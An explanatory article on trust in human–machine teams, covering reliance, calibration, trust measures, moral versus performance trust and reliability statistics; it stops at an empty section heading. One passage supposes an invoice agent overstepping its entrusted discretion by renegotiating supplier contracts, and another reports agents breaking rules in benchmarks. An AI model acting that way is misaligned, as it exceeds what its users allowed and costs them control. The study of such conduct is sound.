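# Trust in human–machine teams: reliability, transparency, explainability and human-like machine features

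## Human–machine teams and the meaning of trust

A human–machine team is a group of people and machines that work towards a shared goal, each with its own role and each dependent on the others. The machine may be a robot, a program that flies an aircraft, or an AI agent, which is software that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Research on these teams, usually called human–AI teaming or human–autonomy teaming, draws heavily on older work about pilots and plant operators who supervised automatic equipment. Trust is one of its main subjects because people who work with a capable machine cannot check everything it does. They must decide when to depend on it, and they may do so too much or too little.

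### What makes a group a team

The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes its definition of a team from research on human teams. It defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and work together toward a particular goal. A machine can belong to such a group if it takes on a role and can work interdependently with the other members. The report adds that a teammate need not resemble a human, since people and animals make good teams, and that counting a machine as a teammate does not reduce human control, since who commands whom is a separate matter. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a review of the field's terminology, uses a narrower definition. It reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, which also involves social bonding. This would exclude many working arrangements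 in which people have to decide whether to depend on a machine, so the National Academies' wider definition seems more useful for studying trust.

To count as a teammate, a machine needs some freedom of action as well as interdependence and a shared goal with a human. A crane operator depends on the crane, but that does not make them a team. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with two machines to which a fighter pilot might entrust their life. The pilot sets a heading on the autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, and can easily verify that it is performing its rigid function. The same pilot would probably recoil from a dangerous mission in which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted human wingman, because flying with the drone means giving up control in the belief that it will help when needed. Lyons and colleagues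 concede that the boundary is partly subjective, since both machines run on algorithms. The criterion is still workable. Another review, also titled *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, required a degree of self-direction, a distinct role and interdependence, and found 76 empirical articles that qualified.

Three cases show the range. In the first, a foot patrol sends a robot ahead to look for threats. The robot picks its own path through the search area, and the soldiers choose their route partly on its reports. If they steered it by remote control and watched its camera feed, it would be a tool rather than a teammate.

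The second case exists in the laboratory. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of three-member crew operating an unmanned aircraft, including crews with a computer program as pilot. According to the National Academies committee's account of this line of work, the program could exchange messages with its human crewmates in a restricted form of English but did not anticipate what they needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the processing of targets. Over time the people adopted the program's habits, and coordination broke down throughout the crew.

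A hypothetical example of the third is an office group that has an AI agent reconcile supplier invoices. The agent has access to the accounts and permission to write to suppliers. Two colleagues use its output to prepare the month's payments. Nobody rereads every invoice, and if the agent has matched one wrongly, the group pays the wrong sum.

Two claims recur in discussions of such teams. The first is that trust depends on the machine being reliable (it performs its task correctly and consistently), transparent (its teammates can see its state and limits) and explainable (they can get understandable reasons for what it did). *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which distils three research workshops, reports that people in the field often name transparency and explainability as prerequisites of trust in AI. The second claim is that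 human-like features, such as a face, a voice or a conversational manner, help a machine gain acceptance, meaning that people become willing to work with it and have it in the team. The National Academies committee was openly sceptical of this claim and judged such features misleading, given how much AI differs from people. Both claims concern what increases trust or acceptance, and neither establishes whether the added trust is justified.

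### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most researchers use the definition from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to harm. If a patrol knew for certain what its robot would find, it would not need to trust the robot. If a wrong report could do no harm, trust would hardly matter. Because the attitude is tied to a goal, a soldier can trust the robot to spot people but not to spot wires. Philosophers dispute whether a machine is the kind of thing people can trust, but the definition gives researchers something to measure.

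In 1995, the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed the main rival definition, that trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. This makes trust an intention rather than an attitude. *Trust Us* compares the two definitions and combines them in one model, in which a person forms an intention by weighing their attitude against the perceived risk. A patrol leader with the same attitude towards the robot in both places might therefore follow it across a training ground but ignore it near a minefield.

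Lee and See treat trust as an attitude within a sequence they borrow from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, which means following the machine, delegating to it, or leaving its work unchecked, whatever the person feels about it. Trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

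People can also rely on what they do not trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used interviews and think-aloud sessions with students, who called AI systems shallow and weak at mathematics and trusted human experts more. Yet they relied heavily on the AI and much less on the experts. One student explained that at two in the morning AI was the only option. The students' trust depended on how competent they thought each source was, but they relied more on AI because it was available and socially easier to use. Interviews of this kind cannot show how common the pattern is.

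A machine's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Lee and See group the information that bears on trustworthiness into three categories: performance (what the machine does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Reliability, transparency and explainability fit this scheme fairly well. Reliability concerns performance, while transparency and explainability largely reveal process and purpose.

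### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and undertrust falls short of it. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but Tielman and colleagues reserve that word for the stronger belief that the other party may not act in one's interest. A person who does not know whether a new robot is capable undertrusts it but does not distrust it in the latter sense.

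Trust can match a machine's capability on average but not in particular cases, so Lee and See add two further concepts. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large improvement in the machine produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A colleague in the office group whose trust has high functional specificity would accept the agent's matching of typed invoices but recheck the handwritten ones. With high temporal specificity, the colleague's trust would also drop in the week a supplier changed its invoice format and recover afterwards.

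In *Humans and automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish two corresponding failures of behaviour, misuse (overreliance on automation) and disuse (its neglect or underuse). They also describe abuse, where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people left to work around it. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

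Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which become common when designers forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one check in a thousand involves a real fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of the harmless checks. In a thousand checks, the alarm will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding reasonably to experience but will still miss the real fault. Overtrust can lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but the terms in each pair are not synonyms. A tired operator, for example, may leave a machine unchecked without thinking highly of it.

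### How researchers measure trust

Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires. Participants rate how much they trust the machine, how competent it seems or whether they would use it again. These ratings capture trust as an attitude, or at least the attitude people report, and usually reflect a general impression of the system rather than a judgement about one particular output.

Advice-taking experiments measure behaviour. In the judge–advisor method, a participant makes a decision, receives advice and decides again. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used a conversational version. Their participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each, and then gave a final answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they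 followed a consistently helpful AI advisor 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed the helpful advisor 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, and the advisor's record made no reliable difference.

If participants see the advice before they answer, an experimenter cannot tell who followed it and who would have given the same answer anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether reliance was appropriate, and 20 of them asked for an answer both before and after the advice. This design lets researchers separately count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. The same people can make both errors, and a single "reliance score" would blur differences between groups. *Measuring Human Resilience to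 Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that non-experts judging art switched to correct advice in about 31% of the cases where they had started out wrong, and kept a correct answer despite wrong advice in about 67%. In a dermatology task with professionals, the figures were 10% and 85%.

The remaining measures track monitoring, such as how often an operator looks at the machine's display, opens the raw data or catches a failure. Researchers assume that people who trust a machine check it less, but this isn't always true. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

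People who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the automation literature and found that correlations between measures of trust and reliance were quite low on average. The two can also respond differently to the same event. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the use of an AI tool after watching it make errors. More errors lowered use. Whether the errors occurred on easy or hard tasks changed what participants expected of the tool but had no significant effect on how much they relied on it.

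The most important case for safety is what happens after a machine's performance falls, and there is little evidence about it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice under risk or conflicting information. They conclude that a drop in reported trust does not consistently bring a matching drop in reliance. Only one of the six, the incentivised experiment in Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck's *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024), deliberately exposed participants to AI errors and then tracked their behaviour. According to the review, trust ratings fell modestly after the errors and reliance fell less. Klingbeil and colleagues found that participants relied too much on AI advice that contradicted the contextual information and their own assessment, sometimes to the detriment of third parties.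 Another study in the review varied risk instead of error, and stated trust again changed more than reliance. None of the six formally checked whether reliance tracked the system's actual accuracy over time. A divergence between trust and reliance is plausible, and the low correlations that Patton and Wickens report are consistent with it, but six studies cannot establish how large it is after a failure.

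Reported trust and actual reliance could differ for several reasons. People give an overall judgment on a questionnaire but decide whether to rely on the machine case by case. Checking the machine's work takes time, and a person whose opinion of it has dropped may still have no better alternative. Fike and colleagues suggest that users may also attribute occasional failures to a difficult situation rather than a weak system.

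### Why accurate trust can beat more trust

A hypothetical patrol has a scouting robot that identifies threats correctly 90% of the time in open ground and 60% of the time in towns. Its human scout is correct 75% of the time in both. Half the missions are in open ground and half are in towns, and on each mission the patrol acts on either the robot's report or the scout's.

| Rule | Open ground | Towns | All missions |
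|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the robot | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never follow the robot | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the robot only in open ground | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

If the patrol relies on the robot equally on open ground and in towns, its accuracy is the same at any level of reliance, from none to total. If it follows the robot on a fraction *p* of open-ground missions and a fraction *q* of town missions, its overall accuracy is 75% plus 7.5 percentage points times (*p* − *q*). A friendlier voice or a confident manner that raised reliance from 40% to 80% in both settings would therefore leave accuracy at 75%. A patrol that always followed the robot in towns and never in the open would drop to 67.5%.

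The example also shows why calibration on average is too weak a goal. A leader who puts the robot's accuracy at 75% is exactly right about its overall record, but that figure doesn't help the leader decide when to rely on the robot. The leader also needs specificity, which means knowing where the robot performs well.

These results depend partly on the equal split between terrains. If 80% of missions were in open ground, always following the robot would give 84%, against 75% for never following it, so more trust of any kind would help. Selective reliance would still do best, at 87%. Its advantage depends on the robot and the scout having different strengths. If the human scout also scored 90% in the open and 60% in towns, every rule in the table would give 75% with an equal split. The National Academies committee cites Chiou and Lee for the general result that calibration does not matter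 when the performance of person and machine is highly correlated. It also cites a second qualification, that relying on a machine that does the task worse than a person can make sense if it frees the person for something more important. Accuracy on the one task is therefore not always the right measure.

### How to read the statistics

Experiments on trust report their results in a few standard forms. A standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If people rate one robot 5.5 for trust and another 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1, the standardized difference is 0.5. By a loose convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.5, with bell-shaped scores, about 69% of the higher group score above the average of the lower one. A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures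 how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Its square gives the share of variation they have in common, so a correlation of 0.3 between trust and reliance would leave 91% of the variation in reliance unexplained. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. Heterogeneity is the variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. It matters most when a meta-analysis pools many experiments into one average. If the pooled difference is 0.5 and true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.4, the effect in most settings would fall between about −0.3 and 1.3, and in some settings the design feature would lower trust.

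*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* found that misleading advice cut participants' accuracy on an art task from 51.2% to 34.0%, a loss of 17.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.3 to 20.2). Participants who performed better under misleading advice tended to perform worse when the advice was correct (correlation −0.42). So resistance to bad advice reflected, to a fair extent, a general tendency to resist advice.

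## Trusting a machine and merely relying on it

Questionnaires and advice-taking experiments measure how much people trust or depend on a machine, but they reveal little about people's reasons for trusting it. People usually trust a human colleague for their character as well as their skill. Researchers disagree about whether trust in a machine also depends on something like character, and one philosophical argument holds that if it doesn't, people are only relying on the machine, not trusting it.

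### Grounds for trusting people and automation

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, reduced earlier accounts of trust at work to three qualities that people look for in one another. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an employee with technical analysis but not with a first call to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the other party seems to want to do good to the person trusting them, aside from any personal gain. Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. The lack of any one of these can undermine trust. An able, honest mentor with no attachment to a junior colleague might pass on mistakes the junior confides, while a kind mentor without ability could accidentally damage the junior's career.

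Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, so subordinates keep bad news to themselves.

Lee and See match their three categories for automation to Mayer and colleagues' grounds for trust: performance to ability, process to integrity, and purpose to benevolence. Process includes whether the machine's algorithms suit the situation, and purpose includes whether people are using the machine as its designers intended.

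The two schemes match only loosely. Benevolence is directed at the person doing the trusting, whereas a machine can work exactly as its designers intended and still serve its owner at the operator's expense. Mayer and colleagues also treat a person's unreliability as a lack of integrity, while Lee and See count reliability as performance. That difference makes sense, because a person who keeps missing deadlines is breaking promises, which a robot with a high error rate is not. Lee and See acknowledge that loyalty, benevolence and shared values are central to trust between people and depend on intentions, which automation lacks. They answer that automation embodies the intentions of its designers.

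The grounds for trust can also matter in a different order with machines than with people. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter early in a working relationship and benevolence to matter more as evidence of it accumulates. Lee and See report an experiment by Muir and Moray in which faith in the machine came first, followed by dependability and then predictability. The operators had read a description of the machine's purpose before they had seen it do much. Trust in a newly installed machine may therefore depend largely on what its maker says it is for.

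*How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled 338 studies of trust between people. In experiments, the strongest predictors of how trustworthy someone seemed were their reputation and their closeness to the person judging, but this ranking is tentative because only 60 of the 2,185 effect sizes came from experiments. A machine can easily acquire a reputation, but it is less clear what closeness to a machine would mean.

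### Performance trust and moral trust

A different scheme is based on how ordinary people sort words. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe asking participants whether each of 62 words for trustworthy qualities was closer to trust in an agent's capacity or to personal trust. The researchers expected two clusters and found four: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. In a second study, participants sorted 32 words into bins with those four labels, plus one for "other", and agreed on the leading words in each bin between 51% and 88% of the time.

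The questionnaire divides trust into performance trust, which covers being reliable and capable, and moral trust, which covers being sincere and ethical. Its 16 items, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), include "consistent" and "competent" for performance trust and "candid" and "principled" for moral trust. Respondents can mark an item "Does Not Fit", so they don't have to rate a machine on qualities that don't apply to it.

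A later version added benevolence and renamed the sincere dimension "transparent", which can be confusing. The 92 people whose sorting supported this version labelled the relevant words "honest", "authentic" or "candid", so the dimension concerns honesty. Tielman and colleagues instead describe it in terms of understandable functions and reproducible results, which is closer to the engineering sense of transparency. A robot could be transparent in that sense, for example by displaying every sensor reading, and still give a sales pitch that its users find insincere.

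Dividing trust into two dimensions has better support than dividing it into four or five. When people rate an actual agent, the subscales often correlate above 0.5, and statistical analysis typically finds only two factors. Ullman and Malle (2019), in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, assigned 798 participants to 32 conditions in which a robot's behaviour improved or worsened on one of the four original dimensions. Each subscale responded to its own kind of change, but two dimensions fitted the overall pattern best. In *Trust*, a survey of robot experiments, Law and Scheutz (2019) make a similar distinction between performance-based and relation-based trust. The subscales are not yet fully validated, and Malle and Ullman say that human–robot research largely lacks standard criteria for testing new measures.

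### A targeting aid that ignores civilians

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) distinguishes these grounds with an example. An AI system finds enemy vehicles capably and reliably and guides weapons onto them, but it never considers whether civilians are nearby. The law of war forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, so an accurate strike may still be unlawful.

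By Mayer and colleagues' criteria, the aid has ability, but any operator who accepts the law of war would judge that it lacks integrity, because it follows a rule the operator finds unacceptable. Benevolence doesn't cover the problem, because it means goodwill towards the person doing the trusting, and the people in danger are third parties.

Under Lee and See's scheme, the assessment of the aid depends on the goal. The aid performs very well at finding vehicles but badly if the goal is a lawful strike. An operator who understood its process would know that it does not factor in civilians. If its designers built it only to locate vehicles, a crew that lets it select strikes is also using it outside its purpose.

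On Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, the aid would score high for reliable and capable and low for ethical. Its score for sincerity might depend on whether the display reads "vehicle found", which states only what the system has established, or "clear to strike", which would mislead. An overall average would hide these differences. If an operator gave the aid 6 for reliable, 6 for capable and 1 for ethical on a scale from 0 to 7, and marked the sincerity items as not fitting, the other three scores would average 4.3, much the same as for a mediocre system with no particular moral defect.

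Wood compares the aid with a second system that strikes less reliably because its safeguards make it hold back. He argues that the two can't be ranked on a single scale of trustworthiness. Trustworthiness also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while an army unit fighting a comparable enemy might find the same drone trustworthy.

An engineer could reply that the first targeting aid is simply unreliable once its task is properly specified. If a correct output means a lawful target, the aid fails whenever it selects a vehicle beside a crowded bus stop. This reply works as long as somebody has written every relevant constraint into the specification. When we morally trust a human colleague, we also trust them to respect constraints that nobody thought to list, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a machine.

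### The objection that machines cannot betray

*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, gives the standard account of how trust differs from reliance. To trust someone is to depend on their goodwill, but people can rely on another's habits, fears or self-interest without any goodwill. After someone poisons food in a local shop, customers may have to keep shopping there, and they may count on the new security guards to deter another attack. As Baier puts it, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock, and if he had overslept they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier says that trust includes belief in the other's competence as well as their goodwill.

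The argument that people can only rely on machines extends this distinction:

1. A person who trusts is open to betrayal, while a person who merely relies is open only to disappointment.
2. Only a party capable of goodwill or commitments can betray anyone.
3. Machines are capable of neither.
4. Therefore people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Kant's neighbours illustrate the first two, since he made them no promise and did not walk for their benefit. The second premise has to refer to a capacity for goodwill, because a traitor may have no goodwill at the time. Defenders of the third can cite Lee and See, who concede that automation lacks intentions, and Wood, who holds that machines execute processes but do not act in the philosophical sense.

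One reply is to accept the conclusion and locate the trust in the people who design, sell and operate the machine, since they can have goodwill and make commitments. Tielman and colleagues describe a contractual form of trust, in which a person believes that the other party will keep to an agreement. With an AI system, the obligation falls on the developer. This view explains why a hospital that discovers a concealed defect in a diagnostic system may feel betrayed by the vendor. It is less helpful when a developer has been candid and careful but the system still fails in an unforeseen way, and it does not explain why a soldier might trust one robot more than another from the same manufacturer.

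On functional accounts, the first premise is false. These accounts identify trust by what it does, which is to guide people's dependence on something when they are vulnerable and uncertain of the outcome. Lee and See's definition is functional and mentions neither goodwill nor betrayal. Mayer and colleagues' definition falls somewhere in between. It covers a party whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition, so it could include a machine that only seems to have a will of its own.

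Functional accounts can use part of Baier's own analysis. She suggests treating most trust as entrusting, in which one party gives another some care of something valued and some discretion over how to look after it. Goodwill is not enough to be trustworthy in this role, since a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped even if the motive was kind. An AI agent allowed to write to suppliers has similar discretion, and it would overstep if it renegotiated their contracts when its job was to query invoices. Its users can reasonably ask whether it stays within the limits of what they entrusted to it without first settling whether it means well.

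The remaining reply is based on how people respond to machines, since they do apply moral terms to robots, though somewhat selectively. According to Malle and Ullman, respondents choose "Does Not Fit" more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. In Ullman's doctoral research, information about an agent's kindness changed ratings of its benevolence more than those of its other qualities, whether the agent was a robot or a human. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports that after a small humanoid robot breached participants' trust, their moral trust fell significantly but their performance trust did not. That experiment is weak evidence by itself. Technical problems with the robot removed ten of the 24 participants, and with 14 people left, the result for performance trust (p = 0.07) cannot show that it was unaffected.

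These findings show that people have something like moral trust in machines, but not that any machine deserves it. A person can sincerely feel betrayed by a robot and be mistaken in thinking that it betrayed them.

The objection does little to settle how to use the word "trust", because researchers can say which attitude they are measuring. It is more useful as a point about evidence. Goodwill gives people a reason to expect help in situations nobody has discussed. A human scout who cares about the patrol will mention a flooded road even if ordered only to look for enemy soldiers. A robot scout will report the flood only if its design or training happens to cover it, so a patrol needs more specific grounds for depending on the robot than on the human.

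### The dispute over calling machines teammates

A similar disagreement concerns the word "teammate". The National Academies committee accepts machines as teammates, and *AI, Trust, and Teaming* goes further. Wood proposes that professionals first see themselves as handlers of autonomous systems, like the handlers of working dogs, and eventually see the systems as collaborators.

Good human teammates share an understanding of the task and of one another, and they put the group's goals ahead of their own. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in *Can robots be teammates?* (2007) that robots lack human-like mental models and a sense of self, so people would find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. They recommended building teams around the ways robots and people complement each other. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers who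 set out to build a teammate tend to imitate people and neglect what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases or using sensors that exceed human senses. He adds that calling machines partners can obscure the fact that people remain responsible for the results. He prefers to call them powerful tools under human control.

Part of this dispute is about what "teammate" means. Groom and Nass require more of a teammate than the National Academies committee does, so both can be right about the same robot. But Groom and Nass's prediction that people will not trust robots as teammates is empirical, and so is Shneiderman's concern about responsibility.

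### Responses to artificial and human partners

Studies that give some participants an artificial partner and others a human one are relevant to both points. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 such studies and pooled 468 effect sizes from 146 of them. It included only comparisons in which the artificial agent and the human performed equally well. The agents ranged from chatbots to robots, and experimenters secretly controlled some of them. The table gives standardized differences, and a negative value means the response was weaker with an artificial partner.

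| Response | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Trust reported | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Participant's task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |
| Partner's perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Participant's moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Responsibility attributed to partner | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
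| Agency attributed to partner | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |

People behaved about as trustingly towards artificial partners as towards human ones. Zhou and colleagues found in a Bayesian analysis that the data were about 13 times more likely if trusting behaviour did not differ than if it did. For reported trust the ratio was only about three, so reported trust may still be modestly higher for human partners, and results varied widely between studies.

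Participants showed less moral engagement with an artificial partner, meaning fewer moral acts and intentions, or less guilt. They also behaved less generously, for example by sharing less money in games where one player decides the split (a difference of −0.65). These measures describe how people treat the machine, not their moral trust in it, and they do not show that participants thought it dishonest or unethical.

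Participants regarded artificial partners as much less capable of intentional action than human ones, yet trusted them about as much. This fits a functional account of trust better than Baier's. A defender of Baier could answer that the experiments measured only reliance and confidence, and that calling these "trust" assumes what is in dispute. The results count only partly against Groom and Nass's expectation that people would find robots untrustworthy, because participants worked in pairs rather than larger teams and were asked about trust rather than team membership.

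Shneiderman's concern about responsibility would be most pressing if people readily blamed the machine. Participants attributed less responsibility to it than to a human partner, but this difference comes mainly from online studies in which they imagined an interaction (−0.63). In the three laboratory studies with live interaction, the estimate was −0.19, with an interval from −0.59 to 0.21, which is too imprecise to show whether a difference exists. A lower score for the machine also does not establish that anyone else accepted the responsibility.

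Matching the partners' performance makes the comparison fair but limits what it can show about calibration. People who trust a machine and an equally capable human to the same degree could still be overtrusting both. The competence ratings do suggest a bias, since people judged artificial partners less competent despite the matched performance. The gap was −0.61 when the partners looked different and −0.17, which was not statistically significant, when they looked alike. The pooled studies all date from 2003 to 2024, so they provide little evidence about responses to more recent AI agents.

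Aalborg University Business School describes another meta-analysis, of 327 customer service experiments with almost 282,000 participants. Customers did not necessarily rate artificial agents above human employees, but the difference was often smaller than one might expect.

### Whether trust must run both ways

Trust between colleagues is usually mutual, and each person knows something of how the other sees them. Lee and See point out that trust in automation lacks this symmetry. They cite an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same program ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but this belief did not affect whether they delegated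 to the machine. One possible explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but bear it alone when they work with automation.

Tielman and colleagues nevertheless regard trust in a human–AI team as mutual, and they use "artificial trust" for cases when the machine does the trusting. There is a practical need for it, since an invoice agent will waste time and money if it rechecks everything its human colleagues enter, and will pass on their mistakes if it never checks.

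Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether language models strike this balance. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and decides three times whether to delegate, check, help or take over. They could calculate the best choice at each stage because each scenario specifies the partner's possible behaviour and the cost of every action. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

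The models often tested their partners unnecessarily. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs at all. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a trial that lowered the expected loss by only 0.046. Some models also responded to evidence in the right direction but bought too much protection. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract if the partner succeeded and switch to payment by results if it failed. Sonnet and Gemini instead chose payment by results after success and a more protective guaranteed contract after failure.

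Real colleagues don't come with stated probabilities and prices, so these scores may not carry over to an office. Although Chu and Huang use the word "trust" in their title, they measure what the models do, which is reliance. A team needs its machines to rely on people to the right degree, and this can be achieved and tested without deciding whether a language model has any attitude towards its colleagues.

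## Reliability: how a track record builds and destroys trust

People who work with a machine see it succeed and fail, and this record is the easiest evidence of its performance for them to gather themselves. Failures usually lower the trust people report, but they affect what people do less consistently. The word "reliable" also covers several properties, and a machine can have some of them without the others.

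### Accuracy, consistency, predictability and severity

Average accuracy is the share of tasks that a machine gets right. Suppose the office group's invoice agent matches 90% of invoices correctly. If it fails on every handwritten invoice and no others, it is also consistent, because the same invoice always gets the same result, and predictable, because the people who work with it can soon tell where it will fail. If it fails at random, it is neither consistent nor predictable, even though its average accuracy is the same. Errors also differ in severity. An unmatched invoice takes someone a few minutes to sort out, while paying a supplier twice costs the group money.

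In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured properties such as consistency and predictability separately in AI agents. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1. An agent with an even chance on every task is also right half the time, but would score close to 0 over many runs. They measured predictability by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its results, which is narrower than testing whether a teammate can foresee its failures.

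Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability that it breaks a rule and the average severity of the breach, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent that commits low-severity breaches in 10% of tasks would score 0.975, and so would one that commits high-severity breaches in 2.5%. The researchers therefore also report frequency and severity separately, and they leave safety out of the overall reliability score so that an average cannot hide rare disasters.

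Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose faster than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Most models coped well with simulated technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of tackling a task. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, but the results suggest that a team that switches to a more accurate agent may not get a more consistent one.

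### Estimating reliability from outcomes

A simple Bayesian estimate shows how much a track record should change someone's mind. Bayesian estimation starts from a belief and revises it with each observation. If every level of reliability seems equally likely at the outset, and the machine's chance of success stays constant, the probability that it will succeed next time is

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

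The formula works as if the observer had already seen one success and one failure. It gives 0.50 before any trial, 0.67 after one success and 0.33 after one failure, and it approaches the observed success rate as trials accumulate.

Suppose the patrol from the earlier example has now sent its scouting robot on 20 missions in each terrain.

| Record | Successes | Missions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
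| Open ground | 18 | 20 | 19/22 = 0.86 |
| Towns | 12 | 20 | 13/22 = 0.59 |
| Both pooled | 30 | 40 | 31/42 = 0.74 |

The human scout is right 75% of the time in both terrains. A leader who keeps separate records for each terrain will use the robot in open ground and the scout in towns, while one who pools the records will conclude that the robot is slightly worse than the scout and leave it behind everywhere. More missions would make the pooled estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for both terrains.

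The formula also shows that reacting more strongly to failure than to success isn't necessarily a bias. After 18 successes in 20 missions, another success raises the estimate from 0.864 to 0.870, while a failure lowers it to 0.826. The failure moves the estimate about six times as far because failure is more surprising from a good machine. The order of events doesn't affect the estimate, so two failures at the start count as much as two at the end.

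A good record can mislead even someone who applies the formula correctly, because conditions may change. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 participants to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between an enjoyable safari trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding. The robot worked flawlessly until the fourth week, then failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if nobody checked. Trust rose quickly, and participants checked less often. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little or only temporary effect compared with participants' own experience.

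After 21 successes in a row, the formula gives 22/23, or 0.96, so it was reasonable to check less often. Whether the checks were too few depends on the stakes. A 4% chance of failure is easy to accept when failure means a missed snack, but it may justify a daily drive when a cat's life depends on the meal.

### Plant operators, inertia and self-confidence

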